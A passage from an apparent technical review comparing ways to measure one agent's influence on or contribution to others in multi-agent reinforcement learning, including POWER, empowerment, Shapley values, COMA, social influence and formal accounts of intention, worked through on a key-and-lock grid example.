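The two POWER values are the average best of 4 random draws and the average best of 8. Selmonaj and colleagues notice that player 2 gains a path as it becomes more certain, but they then follow Franzmeyer and colleagues in using policy entropy as a stand-in for the number of future states. The lock example is a counterexample to using entropy this way. It doesn't show that additional options are useless, because player 2 becomes certain about going left only after going left becomes possible.

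Empowerment and POWER, the two measures that rise together, can disagree in other environments. Turner and colleagues describe two environments in which an agent has equal empowerment at every horizon, but can choose an intermediate state and a final state independently in only one of them. POWER is higher in that environment because the agent can obtain more combinations of rewards. Empowerment doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the final state.

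POWER is also hard to apply to a trained agent because it assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward function. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that an ordinary buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the measure, based on the best policy the agent can actually find for each reward function. A frozen policy network behaves the same way whatever the reward function. If the rewards of different states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the network's long-run reward, averaged over reward functions, is the same from every state, so this version assigns it equal power in every state. The measure is informative only if the agent can plan or retrain for a new goal.

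### Influence without capability

An agent can have a great deal of influence and still be unable to get anything it wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study this gap for a person who works alongside a robot that does not know the person's goal. Their central quantity is goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal $G$ and the sequence of states $\xi$ that results when the person pursues it. They prove that

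$$B \;\leq\; I(G;\xi) \;\leq\; I(A \to \xi) \;\leq\; \mathcal{E}.$$

The term on the right is empowerment, here the capacity from the person's actions to the whole sequence of states. The term next to it is the directed information that the person's actual actions generate. If the possible goals are mutually exclusive and equally likely, the lower limit $B$ rises with the person's chances of attaining each one. Someone who could reliably attain any of them must therefore reveal a good deal about which one they are pursuing, and must have at least that much empowerment.

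These results do not hold in reverse, because a policy that gives a person more empowerment can leave them unable to reach any goal. In one example, the person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot policy blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches that are irrelevant to the goals. The person has eight choices at each step, counting doing nothing, so there are 512 possible sequences and empowerment is 9 bits. Another policy freezes the switches and lets the person reach any one of the goals. There are then only 13 possible sequences, because the person can reach one of the four goals at any of three steps or never reach one, and empowerment is 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first policy.

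Goal revelation can also mislead. With two goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90 per cent of the time, the sequence of states carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. If the interface is rewired so that each goal produces the other's result, the sequence carries just as much information, but the person never succeeds. The agreement and certainty scores have a similar limitation, since they detect changes in behaviour but don't measure whether the behaviour achieves anything.

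These cases are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was scrambled. Even there, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8 per cent of environments. They disclose that a language model drafted the text and carried out the derivations, though the small examples are easy to check by hand.

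The account of deterministic behaviour is relevant to the ICV. Once the goal is known, a person who pursues it without randomness generates no further directed information, because they could not have acted differently in the same situation. Maximising directed information requires random actions, but pursuing a goal well tends to eliminate them. As an agent gets better at pursuing its goal, its entropy may therefore fall while the influence available to it stays the same.

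### When fewer options help

Extra options can't lower the best reward an agent can achieve on its own, because it can ignore them, but they can lower it when other players are present. Thomas Schelling made this point about bargaining and conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that a player can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down.

Suppose two players approach a narrow corridor from opposite ends, and each must go or wait. The table lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

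| | Player 2 goes | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1 waits | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If neither player knows what the other will do, one equilibrium is for each to go half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5. If player 1 visibly locks the door behind it, it can no longer wait. Player 2 then gets 0 by going and 1 by waiting, so it waits, and player 1 gets 3. Player 1 has doubled its average payoff by giving up an option. This works only because player 2 sees that the door is locked and responds to it.

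Player 2's entropy falls from 1 bit to zero, so player 1's action gets a certainty credit of 1 bit. But player 1 made player 2 more certain by leaving it with a worse choice, which lowered player 2's payoff from 1.5 to 1. The example supports Selmonaj and colleagues' suspicion that having more choices isn't always better in a group.

Commitment is also consistent with the theorem. If player 2's policy is frozen, locking the door is one more action in player 1's environment. It leaves player 1 with one fewer available action but a more reliable way to reach the far end of the corridor, so the availability of actions and the reachability of states can change in opposite directions.

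### Power among several agents

The theorem doesn't determine how one agent's power affects another's, and Turner and colleagues leave this open. When two players' rewards always add up to zero, their values under best play also add up to zero, as do the averages of those values over any collection of reward functions, so whatever one player gains in average value, the other loses. Teammates with a shared reward have no such conflict, and most situations lie between these two cases.

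In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied one of these in-between cases, in which an assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues its own goals in the same space. They generated 400 layouts on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander followed fixed path-planning policies, and each earned a reward for reaching its own goal. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help with the goal it inferred for the user. They did not use the bystander's empowerment in training.

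They compared the bystander's empowerment beside the trained assistant with its empowerment beside one that acted at random. Their estimate measures how much an agent's next move reveals about its position three steps later if everyone moves at random. It is a mutual information, not a channel capacity, because it treats all moves as equally likely instead of searching for the distribution that maximises the information. The table gives the percentage of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander lost empowerment.

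| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself. In other layouts it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing the bystander did not help the user. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to do so, since its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

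The 96 per cent rate is hard to dismiss, but the rates near one half are weaker evidence than they look. The paper counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment below its level with the random assistant as disempowerment. If it set no minimum size for the drop, an assistant with no systematic effect could produce a rate of about 50 per cent by chance. A rate of 27 per cent would then mean that the bystander usually kept its empowerment or gained some. The contrast between the two objectives is more informative than the overall range, because in the last two rows it is too large to be chance.

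In a further test, the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original objective had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also reduced the user's reward. Giving one agent more options can thus reduce another agent's options or reward, and a team total would not show which agent lost out. An ICV summed over all co-players has the same weakness, so the separate scores for teammates and opponents in tag are more useful than a single number.

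### Foraging, tag and football reconsidered

In foraging, it is still plausible that agents with one shared goal benefit from settling on the same apple and that a teammate's move can help them do so. But nothing in the game suggests that options were useless earlier in the episode, when several apples were still within reach. The number of worthwhile actions also fell as value rose, but that count depends on the agents' single reward function, so it doesn't measure how many other goals they could have achieved.

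The tag results fit von Foerster's maxim better than Selmonaj and colleagues' alternative. The prey's expected reward fell as a predator's approach made the prey more certain, and predators, if the misprint is what it appears to be, did better when they were less certain. Selmonaj and colleagues' conclusion that some helpful actions make co-players more decisive and others preserve their flexibility still holds. To find out whether the prey had fewer places to go, they would have to count its reachable positions before and after each predator's move, which they could do with the stored states and a simulator.

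The football results add little evidence about convergent instrumental behaviour. The play before the team's goal suggests that teammates can make a striker more certain to shoot, which is using an opportunity. But nobody measured the striker's other options at that point, and a player in front of an open goal may be certain to shoot even though every pass is still available.

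## Other ways to attribute influence among agents

Selmonaj and colleagues designed the ICV for an observer who has only the agents' policies. If the observer also has the rewards, a critic or a simulator, several methods can measure an action's effect on the outcome directly. The key-and-lock grid shows how much their results can differ. In the calculations below, the lock blocks the only way to the target, the team earns 1 if player 2 gets there, and the probabilities are again invented.

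### Playing without an agent

One way to measure an agent's contribution is to have the team play without it. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) estimated each agent's Shapley value, using the team's reward over an episode as the payoff. For each agent, they sampled $M$ coalitions, played one episode with the agent and one without it for each coalition, and averaged the differences in reward. With $n$ agents, this takes $2Mn$ episodes.

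An agent can't be removed from most games, so something has to act in its place. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying another agent in the coalition. The choice matters in the lock example. If missing players do nothing, each player has a Shapley value of 1/2, as before.

Now suppose that missing players act at random. A random player 1 hits the key in 40 per cent of episodes, and a random player 2 reaches the target in 10 per cent of episodes in which the lock is open. The team's expected reward is 1 with both trained players, 0.4 without player 1, 0.1 without player 2 and 0.04 without either. Player 1's Shapley value falls to 0.33 and player 2's rises to 0.63, because player 2's task is harder to do by chance. Having missing players copy coalition members does not solve this problem, because the empty coalition has no members to copy.

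Heuillet and colleagues tested the method in the Multi-Particle Environment and in social dilemmas, where agents have an incentive to take more than their share of a common resource. They concluded that Shapley values estimated each agent's contribution well, but acknowledged that the values are averages over many episodes and can't explain a single episode or action. For example, we can't tell from Player 1's score of 1/2 that it earned this by stepping on the key, whereas an ICV can be plotted move by move.

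The difference reward, the amount by which the team's reward falls when one agent is removed, takes less computation than the Shapley value. In *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) adapted it into a measure whose computation grows linearly with the number of agents. Their scores correlated strongly with the true Shapley values, and with the agents' individual rewards in environments that provide them. They used the measure to diagnose why some training algorithms had failed in earlier benchmarks.

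In the lock example, the team loses its whole reward if either player is missing, so both have a difference reward of 1. This ranks the players as Shapley values do, though the difference rewards add up to twice the team's reward. The two measures diverge when agents can replace each other. Suppose player 3 stands next to a second key and would open the lock if player 1 didn't.

| | Shapley value | Difference reward |
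|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 1/6 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at the difference rewards would think players 1 and 3 were useless and might remove both. Such errors can occur in teams with spare members even when the correlation across many games is strong.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Training methods need credit for single actions, because they have to make some actions more likely and others less. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, obtains this credit from a central critic. The critic estimates $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the total future reward after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. The advantage of agent $i$'s action is

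$$A^i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi^i(a' \mid s)\, Q\bigl(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-i}, a')\bigr).$$

The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which averages the critic's estimates over the actions agent $i$ might have taken, with the other agents' current actions $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ held fixed. COMA therefore needs no extra episodes, but the accuracy of its credit depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates.

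Suppose player 1 steps on the key with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits. The critic's estimated reward is 0.9 after the step and 0.5 after waiting, since player 1 may still open the lock later. The baseline is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so stepping on the key gets a credit of +0.08 and waiting gets −0.32. The average credit, weighted by the action probabilities, is always zero.

If player 1 learns to step on the key every time, the baseline rises to 0.9 and the credit falls to zero. This suits training, because there is nothing left to improve, but it doesn't suit an observer who wants to know who helped whom, because the most reliable helper gets no credit. An ICV based on the value score has much the same problem, because a good critic's estimate already includes the effect of the step before it happens. The certainty score avoids this problem if player 2's policy responds only once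 the lock is open.

### Influence on another agent's choice

Other researchers have rewarded agents for affecting one another. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added to an agent's ordinary reward a bonus for its causal influence on other agents' actions. The bonus for agent $k$ is

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D\Bigl(\pi^j(\cdot \mid a^k, s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a} \pi^k(\tilde a \mid s)\,\pi^j(\cdot \mid \tilde a, s)\Bigr),$$

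where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first distribution is agent $j$'s policy given what agent $k$ did. The second is the mixture of the policies that $j$ would have had after each of $k$'s possible actions, weighted by how likely $k$ was to take them. Averaged over $k$'s actions, the divergence is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

The ICV also measures a change in player 2's policy, but it compares the policy before and after player 1's move. The table below shows the difference, using the lock example's original probabilities and assuming that player 2's policy stays the same if player 1 waits. All scores are in bits.

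| Chance that player 1 steps on the key | Social influence of stepping | Social influence of waiting | Certainty credit for stepping | Certainty credit for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.02 | +0.72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | +0.72 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 1.29 | +0.72 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Never happens | +0.72 | Never happens |

Social influence is high for an action that player 1 rarely takes and zero for one that it always takes. It can also be high for doing nothing. When player 1 opens the lock nine times in ten, waiting instead makes a large difference to player 2 and scores 1.29 bits. The ICV of waiting is zero because nothing has changed. The ICV is also zero for the assistant that held a door open by standing on a switch, but staying there could have positive social influence if there was some chance of the assistant stepping off.

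Like instrumental empowerment, social influence is never negative, so it would also be positive if stepping on the key confused player 2.

The basic version of social influence assumes that agent $j$ sees agent $k$'s current action before choosing its own, and that agents who earn the influence bonus can influence only agents who don't. The lock game violates both assumptions. To measure influence between trained agents that move simultaneously, an observer would need a simulator to find the state after each of player 1's possible actions and look up player 2's policy in that state. Transfer empowerment, which van der Heiden and colleagues used instead, would need the same simulator but does not depend on how often player 1 steps on the key.

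*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards a different kind of influence, the effect of one agent's action on another agent's next state. Selmonaj and colleagues cite it as a precedent for studying local influence with a causal diagram. A push that moves a co-player would count even if the co-player's policy stayed the same. In the lock example, the result depends on how player 2's state is defined. If the state is only player 2's position, and player 2 has already chosen to go down, opening the lock doesn't change where player 2 is next. The influence appears one step later, when player 2 turns left.

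### Following an action through later reactions

An ICV measures an action's effect only up to the change in a co-player's policy. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) traces the effect to the end of the episode. Its main example is a simulated hospital ward where an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, the reason could be that the treatment was better or that the recommendation would have led the clinician to act differently.

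To separate the two, they compare three versions of the episode:

- The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds freely.
- The AI makes its original recommendation, and the episode runs as it did.
- The AI makes its original recommendation, but the clinician acts as in the first version, and the AI's later actions are those of the second.

The difference in outcome between the last version and the original episode is the effect that passes through the clinician.

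Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, built on this to divide up an action's whole effect. Let $Y_{x,y}$ be the expected outcome if the action under study is $x$ and all later actions are those that would follow $y$. Then

$$Y_{\text{new},\text{new}} - Y_{\text{old},\text{old}} = \underbrace{\bigl(Y_{\text{old},\text{new}} - Y_{\text{old},\text{old}}\bigr)}_{\text{through later actions}} + \underbrace{\bigl(Y_{\text{new},\text{new}} - Y_{\text{old},\text{new}}\bigr)}_{\text{through states}}.$$

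A Shapley value gives each agent a share of the influence that passes through later actions. The influence that passes through states is divided among time steps, according to how much each step contributes to the uncertainty about that influence.

In one simulated case, the patient's treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82. Of that probability, 0.374 came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the patient's condition. The authors suggest using such figures to assign blame. A clinician who couldn't have predicted how the AI would respond would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

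The lock example shows a weakness in this division. In one episode, player 1 waited, player 2 went down and the team failed. If player 1 had stepped on the key, player 2 would have gone left and the team would have earned 1, so the total effect is 1. To measure the part of the effect that passes through later actions, we keep the lock shut but send player 2 left anyway. It walks into the lock, and the reward is 0. The division therefore counts the whole effect as passing through states and none of it as passing through player 2's response.

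We could instead open the lock first and keep player 2's original action. Player 2 then goes down past an open lock, and the reward is again 0. The formula now attributes the whole effect to player 2's response and none to the state. Success requires both changes, so the formula credits whichever one it adds last. Triantafyllou and colleagues average over orders when they divide credit among agents, but not when they divide it between agents and states.

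These methods also require an assumption about chance. Player 2 goes down 60 per cent of the time when the lock is shut and left 85 per cent of the time when it is open. These probabilities don't determine how likely it is that player 2 would have gone left with the lock open on an occasion when it went down with the lock shut. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that the actions can be ranked so that a higher value of a hidden random number never leads to a lower-ranked action. The answer depends on the ranking, and no record of play can establish which ranking is correct. If it is up, down, left, right, player 2 would certainly have gone left, but if it is down, left, up, right, the probability is 92 per cent.

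The 2023 paper found that, in a small game where the true effects were known, a wrong ranking could cause large errors, though reversing the correct ranking did relatively little harm. The sepsis simulations still gave sensible patterns, with the effect that passed through the simulated clinician shrinking as the clinician trusted the AI more and overrode it less. The 2024 paper also measured the effects through the AI and through the clinician separately, without the Shapley value, and found that their sum could differ from the combined effect by up to 95 per cent.

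Analyzing the whole episode matters most when one player's help enables another's, as when player 1 opens a door for player 2, who then clears a path for player 3. Unlike an ICV, this analysis would include the cleared path in the effect of player 1's action. But the observer would need a measure of the outcome, a model of the environment and an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

### MACIE and the sign of synergy

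*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) replaces an agent for a whole episode instead of changing one action. It learns a causal model from recorded play, uses the model to predict how the other agents would react if one agent acted at random, and subtracts the predicted outcome from the real one. With the earlier probabilities for random players, player 1 scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and player 2 scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An optional step computes Shapley values instead.

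MACIE also scores how well two agents work together. If $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are their separate scores, the synergy is

$$\sigma_{ij} = Y(\text{all}) - Y(\text{all except } i \text{ and } j) - \phi_i - \phi_j.$$

Weinberg interprets a positive value as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy. For the lock example the formula gives 1 − 0.04 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.54, even though the players depend on each other. For two agents who could each do the whole job alone, and whose random substitutes always fail, both separate scores are 0 and the synergy is +1. The signs are reversed because each separate score already includes what the pair achieves only together, so the formula subtracts this amount twice.

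The experiments don't settle whether the method works. They covered 90 episodes of four small games, with two or three agents that followed greedy rules instead of trained policies. According to the paper's table, seven of the ten agents did worse than random ones, including all three in a traffic-light game. Yet in the discussion, Weinberg lists that game among those where all agents contributed positively. Weinberg also claims that MACIE runs 50 to 100 times faster than existing causal methods, but estimated those methods' running times from published results.

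### Influence that returns to the agent

An agent may also need to know how its influence on others will affect its own future. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a donation game. One agent gives up some of its own payoff to benefit another, and the recipient then publishes a signal about the donor. Future partners see the donor's reputation and decide how generous to be. A single donation can therefore change many agents' behaviour before it affects the donor, which the paper calls the influence attribution problem.

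Their solution is to calculate the influence as a derivative. If $\theta^i$ are the adjustable parameters of agent $i$'s policy and $s^i$ is its reputation, then the effect of a small change in its policy on partner $j$'s generosity is

$$\frac{d\pi^j(s^i)}{d\theta^i} = \frac{\partial \pi^j(s^i)}{\partial s^i} \cdot \frac{d s^i}{d\theta^i}.$$

The first factor measures how strongly partner $j$ responds to reputation, and the second measures how the agent's policy affects its reputation. Because an agent can't see its partners' policies, it trains its own models of them from public observations and differentiates these models.

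A single learner in an established population reached 99 per cent of the reward available under full cooperation, the same as when it had access to its partners' true policies. Four existing training methods settled on the same output regardless of the partner's reputation. The main experiments kept the partners' rules fixed, so they don't show what would happen if all agents learned at once.

On the key-and-lock grid, the corresponding quantity would be how much player 1's expected reward rises when player 1 becomes slightly more likely to step on the key, including the gain from player 2's response. Unlike an ICV, it can't be computed without player 1's reward. Player 1 can use it to decide how to change its policy, but it doesn't measure what player 1 did for player 2.

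### Agents that act by writing

The 2024 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues includes a team in which a language model acts as a planner, sending instructions to two actors that pick up and deliver coloured objects. In one episode, the researchers made an actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner then sent that actor to the green delivery point. The actor was still credited with all of the effect that passed through later actions. The planner was credited with none of it because instructions can't move objects and the calculation already includes the actor's later movements.

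This is a serious limitation for teams of language models, whose actions are often messages to one another. The ICV handles this better because it can credit an instruction that changes the actor's policy. But it assumes a short list of actions, so several parts of it would have to change for agents whose actions are long texts.

The first difficulty is measuring entropy. A reply of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a maximum entropy of about 3,100 bits, and most of the actual entropy may come from wording. Suppose player 2 announces its move in writing. Before the lock opens, it uses one fixed sentence for each direction, and afterwards it chooses among eight equally likely phrasings for each. The entropy of its direction falls by 0.72 bits, but the choice of phrasing adds 3 bits, so the entropy of its text rises by 2.28 bits and player 1 would get negative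 credit. To avoid this, an observer would have to group the replies by the decision they express and compute the entropy of the decisions.

If the provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, the observer has to estimate them from repeated samples. With 100 samples, the standard error of a probability near one half is still 0.05. Sampling is manageable when the model chooses among four directions, but not when it writes a long plan with many independent parts. The observer would have to break such a plan into separate decisions.

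Conversations also limit the choice of orders. When agents write in turn, the transcript before and after each message provides the intermediate states that the ICV needs. But a reply makes little sense before the question it answers, so most other orders would produce transcripts unlike any real conversation. A fixed order would leave the last writer without a score. It would be better to compare replies to the actual message with replies to other messages the same agent might have sent. This would replace the ICV's before-and-after comparison with an average like the one in social influence, and would separate the effect of what a message says from the effect of receiving any message.

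To compute the agreement score, the observer would have to give each model the other's instructions and history, then compare their decisions. Comparing the texts token by token would fail for models whose tokenizers split words differently.

The table below compares the methods. The COMA figure assumes that player 1 steps on the key with probability 0.8, and the social influence figure assumes 0.5.

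| Method | What it requires | What it measures | Result for the lock example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the reward | Policies, simulator, reward | Each agent's average share | 1/2 each if missing players do nothing | Depends on the substitute; no credit for single actions |
| Difference reward | Policies, simulator, reward | Loss without the agent | 1 each | Zero for agents who can replace each other |
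| COMA | Policies, critic for joint actions | Gain over the agent's usual action | +0.08 for stepping | Zero for an action the agent always takes |
| Social influence | Policies, simulator | Effect on a co-player's choice | 0.40 bits for stepping | Same sign for help and harm |
| Situation-dependent influence | Model of next states | Effect on a co-player's next state | None yet if player 2 goes down | Misses changes in what a co-player intends |
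| Effect decomposition | Policies, causal model, outcome | Effect through agents and through states | 0 and 1 | Depends on order and on an assumption about chance |
| MACIE | Recorded play, substitute policy, reward | Loss if the agent acts at random | 0.6 and 0.9 | Synergy has the wrong sign |
| Reciprocity gradient | Own reward, models of co-players | How to change one's own policy | No score for a single step | Useful to a learner, not an observer |
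| ICV with certainty score | Policies, intermediate states | Change in co-players' certainty | +0.72 bits for stepping | Ignores the outcome and later reactions |

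## What the scores explain about an agent's behaviour and what they do not

Suppose a plot from the foraging game gives agent 1 a certainty-based ICV of +0.7. With the scaling undone, this means that agent 1's moves raised the normalised certainty of the agents still to move by about 0.04 per time step, on average over episodes and orders of play. The score does not show why agent 1 behaved as it did (for example, to guide its teammates) or whether it played well, because both judgements need information that the calculation does not use.

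### Helping by accident

The name Intended Cooperation Value suggests that the score has something to do with the agent's reasons. Formal accounts of intention start from what an agent wants and believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the agent a utility function and a probability distribution over causal models of the world. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The test fixes the outcome $O$ at the value $O_a$ that action $a$ would give it, and checks whether some alternative $a'$ then becomes at least as good:

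$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \;\leq\; \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a',\, O = O_a].$$

If several outcomes together motivated the action, the test fixes them as a group, which must contain nothing superfluous.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this test. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. He did intend to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to receive it anyway.

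The two accounts differ on which outcome an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it as the best outcome the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of a recommendation algorithm that earns the most when its user falls asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends this outcome, even though it has no influence over whether it happens. Ward and colleagues' definition includes only outcomes that the agent believes it can affect.

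On either account, two agents can behave identically but have different intentions. Suppose stepping on the key takes effort, which lowers player 1's reward by 0.1. A helper receives a reward of 1 if the lock opens. A collector receives 1 for a coin on the key cell and nothing for the lock.

| | Helper | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for stepping on the key | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Payoff for waiting | 0 | 0 |
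| Payoff for waiting if the lock opens anyway | 1 | 0 |
| Intends to open the lock | Yes | No |
| Certainty credit in bits | +0.72 | +0.72 |

Once the lock is certain to open, the helper does better by waiting, whereas the collector still has to fetch its coin. Both receive the same credit because the formula contains only player 2's policy before and after the step. The agreement score could not distinguish them either, since both have the same policy in this game.

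An agent can also intend to help and get no credit. If the key jams half the time, the helper expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from trying. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intends to open the lock even when the key jams, but its ICV in those cases is zero.

An observer has to change the game to distinguish the helper from the collector. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition that requires no knowledge of the agent's utilities or beliefs. The observer makes the outcome certain, in this case by starting the episode with the lock open, and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The helper should stop going to the key, while the collector should continue. The test needs a simulator but no rewards, so it would have met the conditions Selmonaj and colleagues set themselves.

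Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

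The behavioural test can go wrong with trained networks. It agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities only if the agent plays optimally after every such change and changes its policy only when doing so is strictly better. A helper that never encountered an open lock at the start of a game might still walk to the key out of habit. The change may also affect more than the outcome. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translates French instructions for making an explosive, but refuses when the user adds that they already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive.

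### Credit for opening a path

Selmonaj and colleagues hold that player 1 deserves credit even if player 2 has already chosen to go down. The principle behind this view is a good one, since player 1 has no control over what player 2 chooses at the same instant and its credit should not depend on that choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly base blame on probabilities from before the action. Leaving costs aside, they measure how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have. If the outcome is that player 2 goes left at its next choice, stepping on the key instead of waiting raises the probability by 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65.

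For praise, however, they also require that the agent intended the outcome, so the collector would get none. They compare the action with a default such as doing nothing, because otherwise Bob would deserve praise for Tom's survival just for not shooting him. The ICV handles that case well, since an action that leaves the state unchanged scores zero. The principle therefore justifies scoring an action by what it makes possible, before anyone knows the result, but it does not justify calling the effect intended.

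### Certainty about a bad move

An agent can also receive a positive score for making a co-player more confident in a bad action. Suppose player 2 trained on grids where the left-hand lock always guarded the target, and an experimenter replaces that target with a pit that gives the team a reward of −1. When player 1 steps on the key, player 2's probability of going left rises to 0.85, and player 1 receives the usual +0.72 bits. The expected loss on player 2's next move rises from 0 to 0.85. A critic trained on the same grids would probably make the same mistake, so the value score would rise too.

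Here, as with the cornered prey, an observer cannot tell from the policies whether greater certainty is good. Selmonaj and colleagues advise interpreting the scores with domain knowledge, so their claim that the method works without value feedback holds only in part. Calculating the scores still requires no reward, but an observer who decides which actions are good is supplying value feedback by hand.

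How much of this knowledge the observer must supply depends on the game. In foraging, knowing that agents must load apples covers many situations. In football, a shot may be right from one position and wasteful from another, so the observer would need a judgement for each kind of position, which comes close to writing a value function by hand. An observer who knows the good action could also use a simpler measure, the change in that action's probability. The probability of going left rises by 0.65 when the useful lock opens and by only 0.05 when the useless ones do. In the grid with the pit, the observer would count a rise in that probability as harm.

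Observers can also use domain knowledge to justify almost any result after the fact. According to Selmonaj and colleagues, agents may help either by making co-players more decisive or by preserving their flexibility. Someone who already believes that an agent is helpful can therefore read a positive score as guidance and a negative one as preserved flexibility. To rule this out, observers would have to write down which sign counts as help in each situation before computing the scores.

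The risk is familiar from other uses of Shapley values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a field study of a corporate data science team. Managers judged a model useful because some of its most important features matched their intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist replied that such models use "a lot of complex math".

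### Criticisms of Shapley explanations

Most published criticism of Shapley explanations concerns the input features of predictive models, and not all of it applies to agents. Kumar and colleagues point out that the analyst has to decide what counts as a feature. Suppose a prediction of 1 requires knowing both $A$ and $B$, so each gets a credit of 1/2. Adding an exact copy of $B$ changes the credits to 2/3 for $A$ and 1/6 for each copy, although the model's predictions stay the same. This is less of a problem for agents, because a second player who can open the lock is a real spare member of the team, not an artefact of the data. The ICV has a similar problem, though, because it gives the same help less credit in a larger team. Even adding a third agent that never affects or responds to anyone would lower player 1's score.

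A high credit also does not mean that an agent would help by doing more of the same. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2 and a credit of +2, yet any change to $x$ would lower the output. Likewise, using a key might open a lock on the first step and close it on the second.

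Kumar and colleagues also argue that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that averaging over every possible contrast is a doubtful way to tell them. For a single order of play, the ICV makes a clear contrast between player 2's policy just before and just after player 1's step. Averaging over orders mixes this contrast with others in which other agents have already moved.

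*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes misleading credits partly to counting sets of features that should have been excluded, whereas in ordinary cooperative games every coalition is acceptable. The same problem can arise with the ICV, because its coalitions correspond to half-finished joint moves, some of which are impossible. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature can be irrelevant to a prediction and still get credit, or be relevant and get none. The second error has a counterpart in foraging, where agents may get no credit for loading an apple together.

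Defenders blame the choice of characteristic function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the usual one causes the errors and proposes a replacement, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys the corrected scores. Applied to agents, this reply puts the focus on the choice of $\nu$. A function that measured the team's success would make the sign unambiguous, but computing it would require the rewards that the ICV is meant to do without.

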